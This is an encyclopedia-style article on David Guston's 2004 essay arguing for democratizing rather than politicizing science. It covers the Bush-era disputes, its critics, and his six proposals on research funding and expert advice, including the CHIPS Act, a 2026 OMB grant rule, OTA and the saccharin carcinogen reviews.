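# David H. Guston's essay "Forget Politicizing Science. Let's Democratize Science!" (2004)

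## The 2004 dispute over politicized science and Guston's argument

David H. Guston is an American political scientist who studies how governments fund science, use it and hold it to account. In the fall of 2004 he published a short essay, "Forget Politicizing Science. Let's Democratize Science!", in the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. He was then at Rutgers University and moved to Arizona State University in January 2005, according to his curriculum vitae.

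By 2004, Americans had been arguing for a year over whether President George W. Bush's administration had politicized science, that is, distorted scientific findings or picked scientific advisers for political ends. Guston thought this argument unproductive. He wanted people to ask instead whether science was democratized, meaning whether the public could get access to it, see how it worked and hold it to account. He then made six proposals, three on how government chooses and funds research and three on how experts advise government.

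### The charges and the White House reply

The dispute escalated in August 2003, when the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Government Reform published *Politics and Science in the Bush Administration* (2003) for Representative Henry Waxman of California. The staff listed more than twenty subjects, from wetlands to missile defense, on which they believed officials had manipulated advisory committees, suppressed or distorted information, or interfered with research. The Department of Health and Human Services had replaced 15 of the 18 members of the committee advising the National Center for Environmental Health. It had also dropped three experts from a committee on childhood lead poisoning and appointed, among others, a lead industry consultant who had testified that a lead level seven times the existing limit was safe for children's brains. Interior Secretary Gale Norton had assured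 Congress that drilling in an Alaskan wildlife refuge would not harm the caribou, after altering or omitting conclusions prepared by the refuge's own biologists. The staff argued that there should be a "clear line" between the work of scientists, who assemble and analyze the evidence, and that of policymakers, who decide how to respond to it.

In February 2004 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, made similar charges in *Scientific Integrity in Policymaking*. More than 60 leading scientists signed an accompanying letter, the *2004 Scientist Statement on Restoring Scientific Integrity to Federal Policy Making*, and about 15,000 others signed it over the next four years. The signers admitted that earlier administrations had occasionally done the same, "but not so systematically nor on so wide a front". In one of their examples, the White House demanded extensive changes to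 the climate passages of a major Environmental Protection Agency report in June 2003, and agency officials gutted the discussion rather than publish something they could not defend. The signers wanted rules against censoring government studies, high professional standards for members of advisory panels, and public access to the studies and the panels' findings.

John Marburger, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, answered the Union's report on 2 April 2004 with a 20-page rebuttal. He called the report "wrong and misleading", according to *Marburger Refutes Claims That Bush Administration Misuses Science* (2004) in Physics Today. The White House responded to the claims one by one. For instance, the *Administration Summary Response* (2004) disputes the charge that it had tried to undermine the link between human emissions and global warming by citing a June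 2001 speech in which Bush discussed the rise in greenhouse gases. Marburger conceded a few minor errors, according to Moulton's *White House Denies Meddling with Science* (2004). According to the journal Science, as quoted in a *News & Views item* (2004), he exposed some errors and incomplete explanations in the Union's report but fell well short of another official's promise to "shred" every allegation.

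By the fall of 2004, each side was accusing the other of politicizing science. The Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank, published a book called Politicizing Science, which Guston describes as a critique of leftist science. The administration had already dismissed Waxman's report as itself a politicization of science.

### Branscomb's alarm and Guston's impatience

Guston's essay appeared in the same issue of the magazine as *Science, Politics, and U.S. Democracy*, in which Lewis Branscomb of Harvard sounded much more worried than Guston. Branscomb had supervised Guston's postdoctoral work a decade earlier and had signed the scientists' letter.

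He began with abuses by both parties. Eisenhower's incoming commerce secretary fired the director of the National Bureau of Standards after its chemists found a battery additive worthless. Nixon abolished the White House science office and the president's panel of science advisers after some scientists spoke out against his plans for a supersonic airliner and an antiballistic missile system. Under Carter, the Department of Energy ordered a study removed from library shelves because it projected more natural gas than the department found acceptable. Branscomb considered the previous two years unique in the number, scope and intensity of the allegations.

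Branscomb's alarm came from his view of where American officials get their authority. He argued that senior civil servants in France and Japan owe much of theirs to the elite schools that trained them, while Americans judge officials by what they do and need trustworthy facts to do that. An administration that shapes the facts to suit its ideology takes away the public's means of judging it, and Branscomb warned that such policymaking could last only through "ever more authoritarian forms of governance". He proposed four rules: the government should publish its criteria for choosing advisers and not test their political allegiance; it should not withhold relevant science from major decisions, and should publish the advice before a regulator decides; it should protect whistle-blowers in its laboratories; and the president should issue a written policy that makes somebody responsible for catching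 violations.

Branscomb also thought the two sides disagreed less about whether the events had happened than about how to interpret them. Guston was more agnostic. He wrote that it was hard to judge, without looking closely at each allegation, whether one side was guilty of worse distortion or both were seeing business as usual through partisan eyes, and he did not look closely at the allegations himself. He even suspected that they were somewhat insincere, and compared them to the police chief's claim in the film Casablanca that he is shocked to find gambling at Rick's, made while he pockets his winnings.

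### From "politicized" to "democratized"

Guston starts with the role of money and power in science. The federal government was providing $120 billion for research and development, and politics decides where that money goes. Academic departments also have their own petty power struggles. If all of this counts as politics, then science is politicized under any president, and asking whether it is politicized is useless for telling a good administration from a bad one.

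Guston also argues that asking only whether science has been politicized crowds out better questions, such as who benefits and who loses from each form of politicization, and which institutional channels are the right ones for political influence on science. For example, a Congress that moves research money from physics to cancer has brought politics into science, and so has an official who removes information about condoms from a government health website. But Congress acts through a public vote on a budget, while the official acts out of sight, and readers of the website have no way of knowing.

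Guston defines democratizing science as creating "institutions and practices that fully incorporate principles of accessibility, transparency, and accountability". He says it also means paying at least as much attention to the effects of research on society as to its scientific and technological output, and insisting that science be popular, relevant and participatory as well as rigorous.

Guston wrote that democratizing science does not require a popular vote on questions about nature, just as democratizing politics does not require a referendum on the prime rate, the interest rate that banks charge their safest borrowers. He rebuts a caricature of his proposal with this comparison, but he also concedes a lot. Many democracies deliberately insulate their central banks from voters, so a scientist who wanted no change at all could accept the analogy. Guston's comparison doesn't settle where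 the technical question stops and the public one starts, which is the central issue.

The boundary is hard to draw. The philosopher Faik Kurtulmuş, in *The Democratization of Science*, also rejects votes on hypotheses, but he wants the public to influence research priorities, how results are published and applied, and standards of evidence. To explain the last of these, he gives the example of a public that intends to close a factory if its emissions harm health and asks scientists whether they do. If the scientists require very strong proof before calling the chemicals harmful, the factory will probably stay open. In choosing how much proof to require, the scientists weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed danger, even though the question they were asked is factual. Kurtulmuş argues that the public should decide how to weigh those harms.

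Guston did not claim that his principles were new. In the 1880s the Allison Commission, a congressional inquiry into the management of federal science, established over the geologist John Wesley Powell's protests that even "pure" science had to be transparent and accountable when the public paid for it. After the Second World War, the creation of the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research, depended on giving it a politically accountable governing structure. Guston's third precedent is a philosophical ideal, the "well-ordered science" of Philip Kitcher of Columbia University. Roughly, science is well ordered when researchers pursue the questions that citizens would choose after learning what the research could offer, hearing one another's needs and deliberating.

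These precedents support different claims. The two historical cases concern accountability for public money, which scientists have been subject to for more than a century. Participation by lay people is a bigger demand, and Guston relies on Kitcher to support it. Kitcher's standard is hypothetical, so a funding agency could use it to criticize a research agenda but not to decide whom to include in its discussions.

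The six proposals are meant to fill that gap. Guston groups them by a familiar distinction between policy for science, which covers decisions about what research to fund and how government oversees it, and science in policy, which is the use of scientific advice in government decisions. Susan Cozzens of the Georgia Institute of Technology described the unwritten rules of both in a letter about Branscomb's article in the magazine's *Forum* (2005). The first is that elected officials shape the broad funding allocations but leave the choice of projects to researchers. The second is that researchers should be able to speak out on regulation and other policy without being punished. She was most disturbed by stories in which the two got mixed and scientists who criticized a policy lost research money. Guston accepts the second rule but wants to loosen the first by letting patients, local residents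 and other lay people take part in choices that custom reserves for scientists.

Guston expected some readers to find his proposals too timid and others to see them as a threat to the integrity of science. He answered that neither science nor democracy has ever been perfected, and that small steps toward values most people already accept could create better conditions for later steps. He admitted that these steps would not democratize science quickly or thoroughly, but said they would not condemn it to "populist mediocrity" either.

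### Whether the argument excuses real distortion

Mark Brown, who taught government at California State University, Sacramento, agreed with Guston that the bickering should stop, but he doubted that anyone could move past politicization without first explaining what it was. In a Winter 2005 letter to the magazine, he defined politics as the meeting of power and conflict. By this definition, an advisory committee is not engaged in politics when it settles a disagreement by fair discussion, but it is when it takes a vote, because voting settles a conflict by giving everyone an equal share of power. Appointing the best scientists to a committee becomes political only if people fight over the appointments or someone uses power to prevent a fight.

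Brown thought this made each camp half right about the other. The administration had apparently used its power to dominate some advisory processes, and its critics had politicized the matter by contesting that domination in public. He meant this as praise for the critics. Feminists and labor reformers had to politicize the family and the workplace before anyone could do much about domestic violence or discrimination, and Brown saw politicized science the same way. In his title, Guston urged readers to forget politicizing science and democratize it, but by Brown's definition they would have to politicize it first.

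Brown pressed the point harder ten years later in *Politicizing science* (2015). He grants that the slogan "science is essentially political" once helped challenge the view that science is value-free, but thinks it has since become counterproductive. If science is always political, researchers cannot compare the times when it is with the times when it is not, and activists achieve nothing by making a quiet institution controversial. Brown therefore distinguishes "political" from "politics." Nearly everything is "political" in the sense of having political causes or effects. "Politics" is the narrower category of purposeful activity that aims at collectively binding decisions where there is power and conflict. Two scientists who disagree about evidence can usually pursue their own ideas separately, so their disagreement is normally not politics.

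Brown cites Guston's essay in that paper to support the view that contesting power relations in science is a precondition for democratizing them. Yet Brown's criticism of the slogan also applies to the start of Guston's argument. Guston shows that science is political by pointing to budgets and departmental squabbles, whereas the charges of 2003 and 2004 were mostly that officials had changed scientists' findings or chosen advisers for their loyalty. The fact that every administration draws up a research budget does not imply that every administration misreports its biologists' findings on caribou, though a reader who stops at "science is deeply political" could easily think so.

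The rest of Guston's argument can support the complaint about distortion and explain what is wrong with it. Judged by his question about proper channels, an official who withholds findings from Congress, as in the caribou case, fails on accessibility, transparency and accountability. Packing a committee with industry consultants fails too, and it may also break the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires a fair balance of viewpoints. But Guston did not apply this framework to the allegations at the time, and in an election year that omission helped the accused officials more than their critics.

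Guston could have made his argument and still objected to the reported abuses, as Abby Kinchy and Daniel Lee Kleinman did in *Democratizing Science, Debating Values* (2005), an essay in the left-wing magazine Dissent. Like Guston, whose proposals Kleinman had endorsed in a letter to Issues in Science and Technology, they oppose a stricter separation of science from politics. They argue that both parties say they want value-free science, which doesn't exist, and that such a separation would misrepresent science and stifle debate. But they also call the evidence of stacked committees and suppressed findings "extremely troubling", and they distinguish deliberate deception from the less intentional biases of ordinary research. They advised the left to defend its policies openly on the basis of values and to stop hiding behind neutral science.

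That advice has a drawback, because if all knowledge is partial, a consultant for the lead industry can say that his is merely partial in a different direction. Distinguishing bias from deception weakens this defense but depends heavily on proving intent. Guston's criteria are easier to apply here because an outsider can check whether an agency published a study without knowing why anyone wanted to suppress it.

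The two programs also overlap more than his title suggests. In their letter, the scientists ask for public access to government studies, and Branscomb wants the criteria for choosing advisers on the public record. Guston could have adopted both transparency measures unchanged. The two sides mainly disagree over who decides what scientists study and whose values set the standards of proof. The "clear line" drawn by Waxman's staff leaves lay people little say in these matters beyond electing the policymakers.

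### When democratic ideals conflict

Brown also objected that "democratic" covers several ideals that do not always go together. Citizens who deliberate in front of cameras may posture instead of changing their minds, so good deliberation may need some privacy, which reduces transparency. It may also need a limit on numbers, which reduces participation. Interest groups rarely represent the whole public, but they often involve more people than a deliberative forum does. Brown concluded that democratizing science would take many kinds of institutions, each serving only a few of these ideals.

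He also noticed that science can easily pass a weak version of the test. If being democratic means being open to view, answering to professional associations and representing the public interest, then science has been democratic for much of its history. Democratizing science becomes controversial when scientists must answer to elected officials or lay citizens, and when anyone who claims to speak for the public interest must first ask the public. Guston's three principles fit either version, but his proposals, which are the part that needs defending, mostly belong to the more demanding one. Guston and Brown evidently found some common ground, since they published an article together in 2009 on democracy and the right to do research.

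### Doubts about democratizing science in general

Other scholars have raised problems with the wider movement for public participation in science, though not with Guston in particular. In *A democracy paradox in studies of science and technology*, Lövbrand, Pielke and Beck (2011) asked whether the movement's advocates meet their own standard. They examined a report for the European Commission, *Taking the European Knowledge Society Seriously*, which borrows its account of legitimacy from theorists of deliberative democracy. Roughly, these theorists consider a decision legitimate if the people subject to it could reach it by reasoning together. But the report also celebrates diversity and dissent, which is hard to reconcile with the theory's rules for reaching legitimate decisions. Pielke argued more bluntly in a blog post about the paper (2011) that experts who say experts should submit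 to public deliberation are nearly always relying on their own authority when they say it.

This objection partly applies to Guston, a professor recommending an agenda that no citizens' panel had asked for. But he appealed to values he thought were already broadly recognized, rather than resting his case on deliberative theory. Several of his measures would also need Congress to pass a law or appropriate money, which is an older kind of democratic test. Pielke concluded that scholars should look to conceptions of democracy other than the deliberative one. The three authors add that the results of public deliberation might justify it if theory cannot, but they considered it an open question whether the existing studies were good enough to show that.

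King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong, in *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*, describe one way the results can disappoint. Organizers may frame a deliberation from the outset as a clash between dissenting positions, so the participants start from a disagreement that may differ from their own.

The most common worry is that citizens do not know enough. Kitcher shared it, despite his faith in well-ordered science. Kurtulmuş quotes his fear that uninformed voters would dismiss research of great scientific significance, favor short-term benefits and channel money to a few "hot topics". Kurtulmuş replies that people can learn. AIDS patients and activists changed AIDS research for the better, residents of Woburn, Massachusetts discovered a cluster of leukemia cases and traced its cause, and parents of children with spinal muscular atrophy collected clinical data and founded a research institute.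 He admits that these cases are exceptional. The people in them also had a reason to study that few others have, because they or their families were ill. For everyone else, he looks to Kitcher's proposal for deliberative polls, in which scientists tutor a representative sample of citizens who then deliberate. He also relies on ordinary representation, in which citizens need only recognize who will act well on their behalf.

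His second worry is capture. Many patient groups take money from industry without disclosing it, and corporations set up fake grassroots organizations. Kurtulmuş answers that people can abuse any public ideal and that designers of participation should plan for it. This is true but thin, because he does not say how. A better answer comes from the allegations of 2003. If Waxman's staff were right, the lead industry gained influence by getting its people onto an expert committee, without needing a citizens' panel. Keeping the public out therefore does not prevent capture, and the useful comparison is between particular bodies and their rules on appointment and disclosure.

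Guston has no answer to the last worry, which is that democracies govern nations while science affects everybody. Poorer countries live with research agendas set in rich ones and with policies that the World Bank or the World Health Organization bases on that research. If being affected by science entitles people to a say in it, people in those countries are entitled to one too. Guston cites Denmark and the Netherlands, where public technology offices already sought citizens' views, but the reforms he proposes are for American agencies, Congress and universities. Harris (2020), in *Science and Democracy Reconsidered*, asks a related question about the whole field: how far its commitment to democratizing science comes from the fact that most of its scholars work in democracies.

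## Three proposals for deciding what research is funded

Others before Guston had wanted research budgets to serve the public better. When Congress was debating the creation of the National Science Foundation (NSF) in the 1940s, Senator Harley Kilgore tried to include the social sciences. Representative Emilio Daddario later got the agency to run an applied program called Research Applied to National Needs. Writing in Issues in Science and Technology, Guston saw problems with both approaches. He argued that social scientists can bend public priorities to suit their discipline as easily as physicists can. He also thought an applied program at a basic research agency is either too small to influence society much or just large enough to threaten the agency's main job. He preferred to bring more people into funding decisions, from single grant applications to billion-dollar programs.

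### Extended peer review

Scientists usually judge other scientists' applications for federal grants. Guston wanted the people who would use the research, and ordinary citizens, to take a larger part in judging applications. He called this "extended peer review" and thought it would bring public priorities into funding without dictating research programs or lowering quality.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, already gave citizens a modest role in reviewing grant applications. A panel of scientists called a study section evaluates each application, and an advisory council that includes citizens then reviews the panel's recommendations. Guston considered the council's review largely a formality. On its website, the NIH acknowledged that consumer representatives could be "extremely helpful" in some areas but held that including them in peer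 review was often "neither necessary nor appropriate". Guston preferred the practice of the National Institute on Disability and Rehabilitative Research, in the Department of Education, which consulted disability communities when it decided what to fund and when it reviewed the work afterwards.

Timing probably explains much of the difference. By the time an NIH council sees an application, the scientists have made their recommendation, and a lay member who disagrees has to persuade the council to overturn it. The disability institute consults lay people earlier, so a wheelchair user can point out that a proposed device is too heavy to lift into a car while there is still time to fund something else. But Guston gave no figures on how often lay people changed a score or a funding decision at either agency, so his comparison shows where they could influence the outcome but not whether they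 did.

Guston thought extended peer review was better suited to mission-oriented research, which an agency funds for a practical purpose such as treating disease, than to disciplinary research, which follows the questions of a scientific field. Mission-oriented research has intended users, who often know things about the problem that the researchers don't, whereas a proposal in pure mathematics has no comparable group to consult. He therefore expected less benefit at NSF, though he thought priorities across a whole area, such as climate research, would improve if funders understood what public decision-makers needed to know. The users in that example are government officials, and consulting them does little for lay participation. Guston's proposal covers both users and citizens, but an agency could easily include one group and ignore the other.

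An obvious objection to lay reviewers is that they can't tell whether an experiment will work. *The Wrong Gatekeeper* (2026), an essay published by Arizona State University's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), proposes dividing the work so that citizens help assess public purposes and social implications while experts remain responsible for scientific quality. It attributes this division to Guston, who co-directed CSPO until 2020, although his 2004 essay does not spell it out. The essayist also thinks that many grants need no citizen panel and that participation matters most when agencies plan whole programs. Involving citizens in that planning is easier to organize than putting lay people on thousands of review panels, but it gives up some of what Guston admired at the disability institute.

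NSF has instead asked its reviewers since 1997 to judge proposals on "broader impacts", including benefits to society, as well as on intellectual merit. Most of these reviewers are still researchers. Guston reviewed the results in *Making the Most of the “Ethical and Societal Considerations”* (2023). Congress redefined the criterion in 2010 amid general disappointment with it, and the philosopher Adam Briggle complained that it treated all impacts as positive, even though some people lose from innovation. His complaint is a good argument for lay reviewers, since people who expect to lose from a technology have more reason to raise those losses than the applicant or the applicant's colleagues do.

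### Science shops

Reviewers, lay or expert, can only choose among the questions that researchers submit. Guston also wanted local people to propose questions. He asked for more support for science shops, which are university groups that research topics suggested by local people.

Suppose residents near a factory suspect that its fumes are making their children cough. They can't afford a laboratory, and few funding agencies would pay for a study of one neighborhood. The staff of a science shop could help them turn the worry into a testable question, such as whether particle levels at the school are higher on days when the factory runs. A researcher, or students under supervision, would take the measurements and report the results to the residents. Guston's own example was an assessment of local environmental health, the kind of applied topic he said was unlikely to draw grant money.

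Guston saw science shops as a way to offset the influence of private money on research. By 2004, private spending on research and development had grown to twice public spending, and changes in intellectual property rules had also turned public research toward the private sector. Companies have little reason to pay for a study of one neighborhood's air, especially if they might be polluting it. Guston suggested funding the shops like agricultural extension, a service Congress has long supported in which universities give farmers practical help.

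The shops would be a very weak counterweight, because a few campus groups answering local questions can't do much to redirect national spending. Guston also hoped that the shops would connect universities with local economic interests, which include the factory in the example above. A shop that depends on local businesses for support might hesitate to measure their emissions, so it would need rules about whose questions it accepts and who can see the answers.

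In his letter to Issues in Science and Technology, Daniel Kleinman, then a rural sociologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, supported the proposals but asked why an academic scientist would take part. He questioned whether work with citizens would help a junior professor get tenure and whether journals would publish the results. Kleinman argued that universities had to broaden their tenure criteria so that scientists got credit for this work. His point applies especially to science shops, since Guston had conceded that some of their topics would not attract grants.

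Kleinman's other condition was broader scientific literacy. He wanted schools to teach not only facts such as what a cell is, but also how social and political forces shape research. For instance, biologists took up the techniques of the physical sciences in the 1930s because the Rockefeller Foundation had the money to push them that way. He also saw a conflict over standards of proof, as Kurtulmuş does in his factory example. Scientists risk their reputations by raising a false alarm, while people worried about carcinogens near their homes would probably prefer a false alarm to a false reassurance. If a science shop applied the usual academic standard of proof to a small neighborhood study, it would often have to report that it had found nothing conclusive, and residents who didn't know about the standard could take that to mean they were safe.

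Universities don't seem to have solved the tenure problem. According to CSPO, a National Academies study of the land-grant universities, which have a legal mission of public service, recommended rewarding community work in tenure and promotion, much as Kleinman had. Guston himself said in October 2025 that university researchers had been off track since the 1980s and had failed to explain clearly the value they deliver, ASU News reported in *Rethinking research impact*. He proposed eight questions for researchers to answer at the start of a project, including who their audience is and which people or networks will help their results affect the world. Some in the audience called his talk "quite radical". The questions are easy to adopt, but a researcher could answer all eight without meeting any local residents.

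### Research on social and ethical implications

The third proposal concerns research on the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of science. The government funded such research alongside its big initiatives on the human genome and nanotechnology, but Guston saw two weaknesses in this arrangement. ELSI researchers worked only in fields the government had already chosen for billion-dollar investments, where the technical work overwhelmed theirs and it was too late to influence whether to invest. Their findings also had no reliable way to reach decision-makers, although the genome program had provided one at first.

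Guston therefore wanted ELSI researchers to start earlier, in fields without such commitments, and to have institutional connections to decision-makers. To pay for more of this work, he proposed setting aside 3 to 5 percent of the budgets of the largest projects and a similar share of every research program above a certain size, perhaps $100 million.

The set-aside does not fit well with the aim of starting early, because the money appears only after the government has funded a program and so can't pay for a study of whether to create it. The lower threshold helps, because researchers could examine a field while its budget was still about $100 million, but work on fields with no large program needs another source of money. Guston also asked for much larger NSF programs on science and society, which could fund that work.

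From 2005 to 2016, Guston directed an NSF-funded center at Arizona State University on nanotechnology in society, where he could try some of these ideas himself. In one project, Ben Wender and colleagues adapted life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental burden from raw materials to disposal. Analysts usually need a finished product for this, but Wender's group applied the method to solar cells at an early stage of research, when designers could still change them.

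Guston had a worse experience as an outside reviewer of an engineering center for synthetic biology. The center's original proposal had no social science component, but NSF required one as a condition of funding. In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act* (2025), by Guston and Daemmrich, he recalls that the social scientists and the center's other researchers lacked a shared vocabulary and mutual respect, and ended up alienated. A set-aside guarantees money for ELSI research, but a center could spend its full 5 percent and still have these problems.

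### The CHIPS and Science Act provision

In 2022 Congress went further than Guston had asked in one respect. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductor manufacturing and research, directed NSF to require "ethical and societal considerations" in funding proposals wherever they apply. The requirement covers every field and programs of any size. In his 2023 article, Guston called it historic because Congress had never asked NSF to do this across its whole portfolio. He urged the agency to consult lay people about how to carry it out. In a reply, *CHIPS and Science Opens a Door for Society*, Representative Haley Stevens of Michigan supported attention to the social context of new technology.

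The wording is weaker than Guston's article suggests. He quoted the phrase that these considerations "shall factor into award decisions", but in Title 42 of the U.S. Code the sentence continues "as deemed necessary by the Director", so the head of NSF decides whether they do. Applicants may describe foreseeable risks and how they would reduce them, or simply assert that no such implications are apparent. The section directs NSF to fund research on the implications of its work but sets no percentage or amount. Because NSF would apply the requirement to individual proposals after creating a program, applicants' answers would come too late to influence whether the program should exist.

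NSF had until August 9, 2024 to revise its instructions, but it did not publish its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) until August 27, and it took comments until November. Guston and Daemmrich, who directs CSPO, saw two ways to revise the instructions. They thought making ethics part of intellectual merit would be more rigorous but would meet more resistance from researchers. A separate addendum, like the data management plan that applicants already submit, would be easier to run, but universities would probably supply boilerplate. They suggested a pilot in the largest or most interdisciplinary programs, partly because NSF would struggle to find qualified reviewers for every program. *FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act* (Seger, 2024) reports that the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology pointed NSF to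 the strategies NIH already used to address ethical concerns in research design.

The requirement appears to have stalled. In January 2026, NSF postponed a new edition of its proposal guide, which would contain the instructions, until the White House had rewritten the rules for all federal grants. NSF released a draft of the guide in July. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) lists some of the changes, including new provisions on research security and public access, but does not mention ethical and societal considerations. NSF could have acted sooner, since it had already changed the guide to carry out another section of the same law, which restricts funding for universities that host Confucius Institutes.

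An NSF program run with philanthropic partners gave more than $18 million to 44 teams working on the responsible design and use of technology. NSF has since archived the program's call for proposals. Under Guston's formula, a single program with a budget of $360 million to $600 million would have set aside that much.

### The 2026 grant rule

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending for the president, proposed the rewrite that NSF was waiting for on May 29, 2026. OMB and more than 40 agencies proposed binding rules for all federal grants, intended to apply to new awards after October 1, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *OMB Proposed Rule Would Codify Trump Administration Policy Requirements* (2026). Senior political appointees would review discretionary awards before agencies issued them, to check whether each fitted the agency's and the president's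 priorities, the national interest and "Gold Standard Science", the administration's name for its own research standards. Scientists could still review proposals, but their recommendations would only be advisory.

OMB argues in its summary of the *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) that the changes would improve transparency, accountability and oversight, prevent the waste of tax dollars and hold grant recipients to the relevant standards. There is also a democratic argument for the rule, which is that voters elect the president who appoints these officials but don't elect peer reviewers.

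Transparency and accountability are two of Guston's three principles, and like OMB, he wanted to loosen the custom of letting researchers choose projects. But he wanted researchers to share that choice with patients, local residents and other users of research, whereas OMB would give the final decision to officials who answer to the president. Their review would also do little for transparency unless they explained their decisions publicly. Vergano (2026), in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say on research grants*, reported that the change would make grant review opaque.

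*The Wrong Gatekeeper*, a reply to the rule, begins with Guston's 2004 essay. The reply concedes much of the administration's complaint: peer review is not democracy, and agencies had attached to grants public purposes that Congress should have debated and authorized. Diversity requirements, for example, often passed as routine administration, while people readily recognized conservative values as ideological. But the reply calls political review of individual awards "partisan substitution". It argues that the mistakes of scientific institutions do not make an appointee competent to judge a virology proposal, and that a future Democratic administration could use the same power to restore its own preferences, so the questions scientists may study could change every four years.

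Guston would have scientists judge scientific merit, Congress define public purposes, and citizens deliberate on contested values. Officials who override a scientific recommendation would have to say that they are making a policy judgment. This last requirement is the most useful, because it would let outsiders see when politics had decided a grant. It would be harder to separate merit from purpose. Guston acknowledges that reviewers already judge a proposal's importance and relevance to society, and someone still has to make those judgments. Congress could settle more of them by writing clearer laws, as he recommends, but a divided Congress often needs vague language to pass a law at all.

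The government received almost half a million responses to the proposal, and opponents threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Congress then passed a stopgap funding law that blocked OMB from issuing or finalizing the rule, or a substantially similar one, through December 11, 2026. The law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it on September 2, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

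The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which opposes the rule, reports in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) that after reading thousands of comments, NSF also removed the provisions of its draft guide that rested solely on OMB's proposal. Guston had dismissed public comment periods as too thin for such decisions and prone to domination by organized interests. He may be right, but this comment period seems to have changed NSF's plans.

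In November, other agencies were still writing parts of the rule into their own policies, and the institute asked Congress to extend the block and apply it to those agencies too. None of the funding bills then under discussion would have extended the block, according to another appeal from opponents, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*.

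## Three proposals for expert advice and technology assessment

Guston's other three proposals concern the advice officials seek from scientists after the research is done, such as whether a chemical causes cancer or a technology is worth backing. He doubted that elections could keep this advice honest because, as he wrote in Issues in Science and Technology, science advice will never move voters the way guns and butter do. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), had also just found that agencies needed better guidance on meeting the Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance requirement. Guston wanted Congress to have its own technology analysts again, expert panels to spell out the rules they follow, and ordinary citizens to advise the government too.

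### A new Office of Technology Assessment

From 1972 to 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on the likely effects of new technologies. Its work on saccharin, which Guston describes in *Institutional Design for Socially Robust Knowledge* (2005), is a good example. In April 1977, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban the sweetener after a Canadian study found that it caused bladder cancer in rats. A 1958 law prohibited adding any carcinogen to food, but the public was furious at the prospect of losing the last sugar substitute on the market.

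Congress asked OTA for a report. OTA's staff reviewed the studies and considered whether saccharin had health benefits for some consumers. They also commissioned laboratory tests of whether it caused mutations, which was unusual for policy analysts. They concluded that saccharin was a weak carcinogen in the laboratory and that studies of people had not shown an effect. Congress then suspended the ban, required labels on products containing saccharin and ordered more research.

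Richard Sclove founded the Loka Institute, which works to make research follow democratically chosen priorities. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010), he rates OTA's reports as rigorous, nonpartisan and good value. But they typically took two years, and some members of Congress complained that this was too slow for legislation. Sclove also thinks the reports made policy analysis look more objective than it can be, since analysts make value judgments when they frame a study. OTA also never developed a way to find out what informed lay people thought.

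Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. Guston, whose curriculum vitae lists a 1987 internship there, wanted it back because he thought the executive branch now had a monopoly on science advice. That overstates the problem, since during the saccharin dispute Congress also heard from GAO and turned to the National Academy of Sciences. Neither belongs to the executive branch, and both outlived OTA. Congress did lose a staff of technology specialists who worked only for it. They could have checked some of the claims that critics accused the Bush administration of distorting, though a report that takes two years would often have arrived after the vote.

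In 2004, Guston placed his hopes in a bill that four representatives had drafted after GAO's pilot project in technology assessment received a positive independent evaluation. The bill would have authorized $30 million for an Office of Science and Technical Assessment inside GAO. The office would have had to make its assessments public, but Congress never created it. By 2010 every attempt to revive OTA had failed, according to Sclove, although in November 2008 Congress had asked GAO to make technology assessment a permanent function. GAO was then considering one or two studies a year, less than a tenth of OTA's output.

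Today GAO has a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which assesses technologies, sets out policy options and oversees federal science programs. Guston thus got much of what he wanted from this proposal, in the agency the bill's sponsors had chosen. But a staff of experts advising elected members does little to involve lay people, which he left to his third proposal. CSPO's essay on the grant rule calls the team underutilized and suggests that Congress also ask it for assessments that involve citizens.

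### Rules for expert panels

Guston's second proposal was that expert panels should state and debate the rules they use to reach conclusions. His model was the committees of the National Toxicology Program, a small federal agency that publishes the *Report on Carcinogens*. Congress ordered this regular list after the saccharin dispute because it wanted a more reliable way to identify carcinogens.

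These rules matter because experts can agree about every study and still disagree about the conclusion. Suppose a chemical gives rats cancer at high doses and nobody has data on low ones. A panel that assumes risk rises in proportion to dose will conclude that a trace is slightly dangerous, while one that assumes the chemical does no harm below some threshold may conclude that the same trace is safe. Guston wanted panels to disclose such assumptions and to have explicit rules on what evidence they may consider, who counts as an expert, what counts as a conflict of interest, which side has to prove its case and how strongly, and how to combine members' opinions.

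The toxicology program had rules on most of these points. Its reviewers used only peer-reviewed studies. To list a substance as a known human carcinogen, they needed sufficient evidence from studies of people. They could list it as "reasonably anticipated" to be a carcinogen on animal evidence alone, but usually only if malignant tumors had appeared in more than one species or experiment. In the mid-1990s the program revised this standard so that reviewers could also consider how a substance causes cancer. If a substance caused cancer in rats through a mechanism that doesn't operate in humans, they could leave it off the list.

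The change led to a new review of saccharin, which had been on the list since 1981. The Calorie Control Council asked the program to remove it, citing the new criteria. Two committees of government scientists voted 7–3 and 6–2 for removal. A third committee, which met in public and included experts from industry, universities and organized labor, voted 4–3 to keep it. The program's executive committee then voted 6–3 for removal, and the edition published in May 2000 no longer listed saccharin.

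If the program had announced only its decision to remove the substance, readers might have thought that the experts agreed. From the votes, they could see that a minority had objected at every stage and that the one public committee had voted against removal. A member of that committee, from the American Petroleum Institute, was absent. If she had voted for removal, the chair would have had to break a tie.

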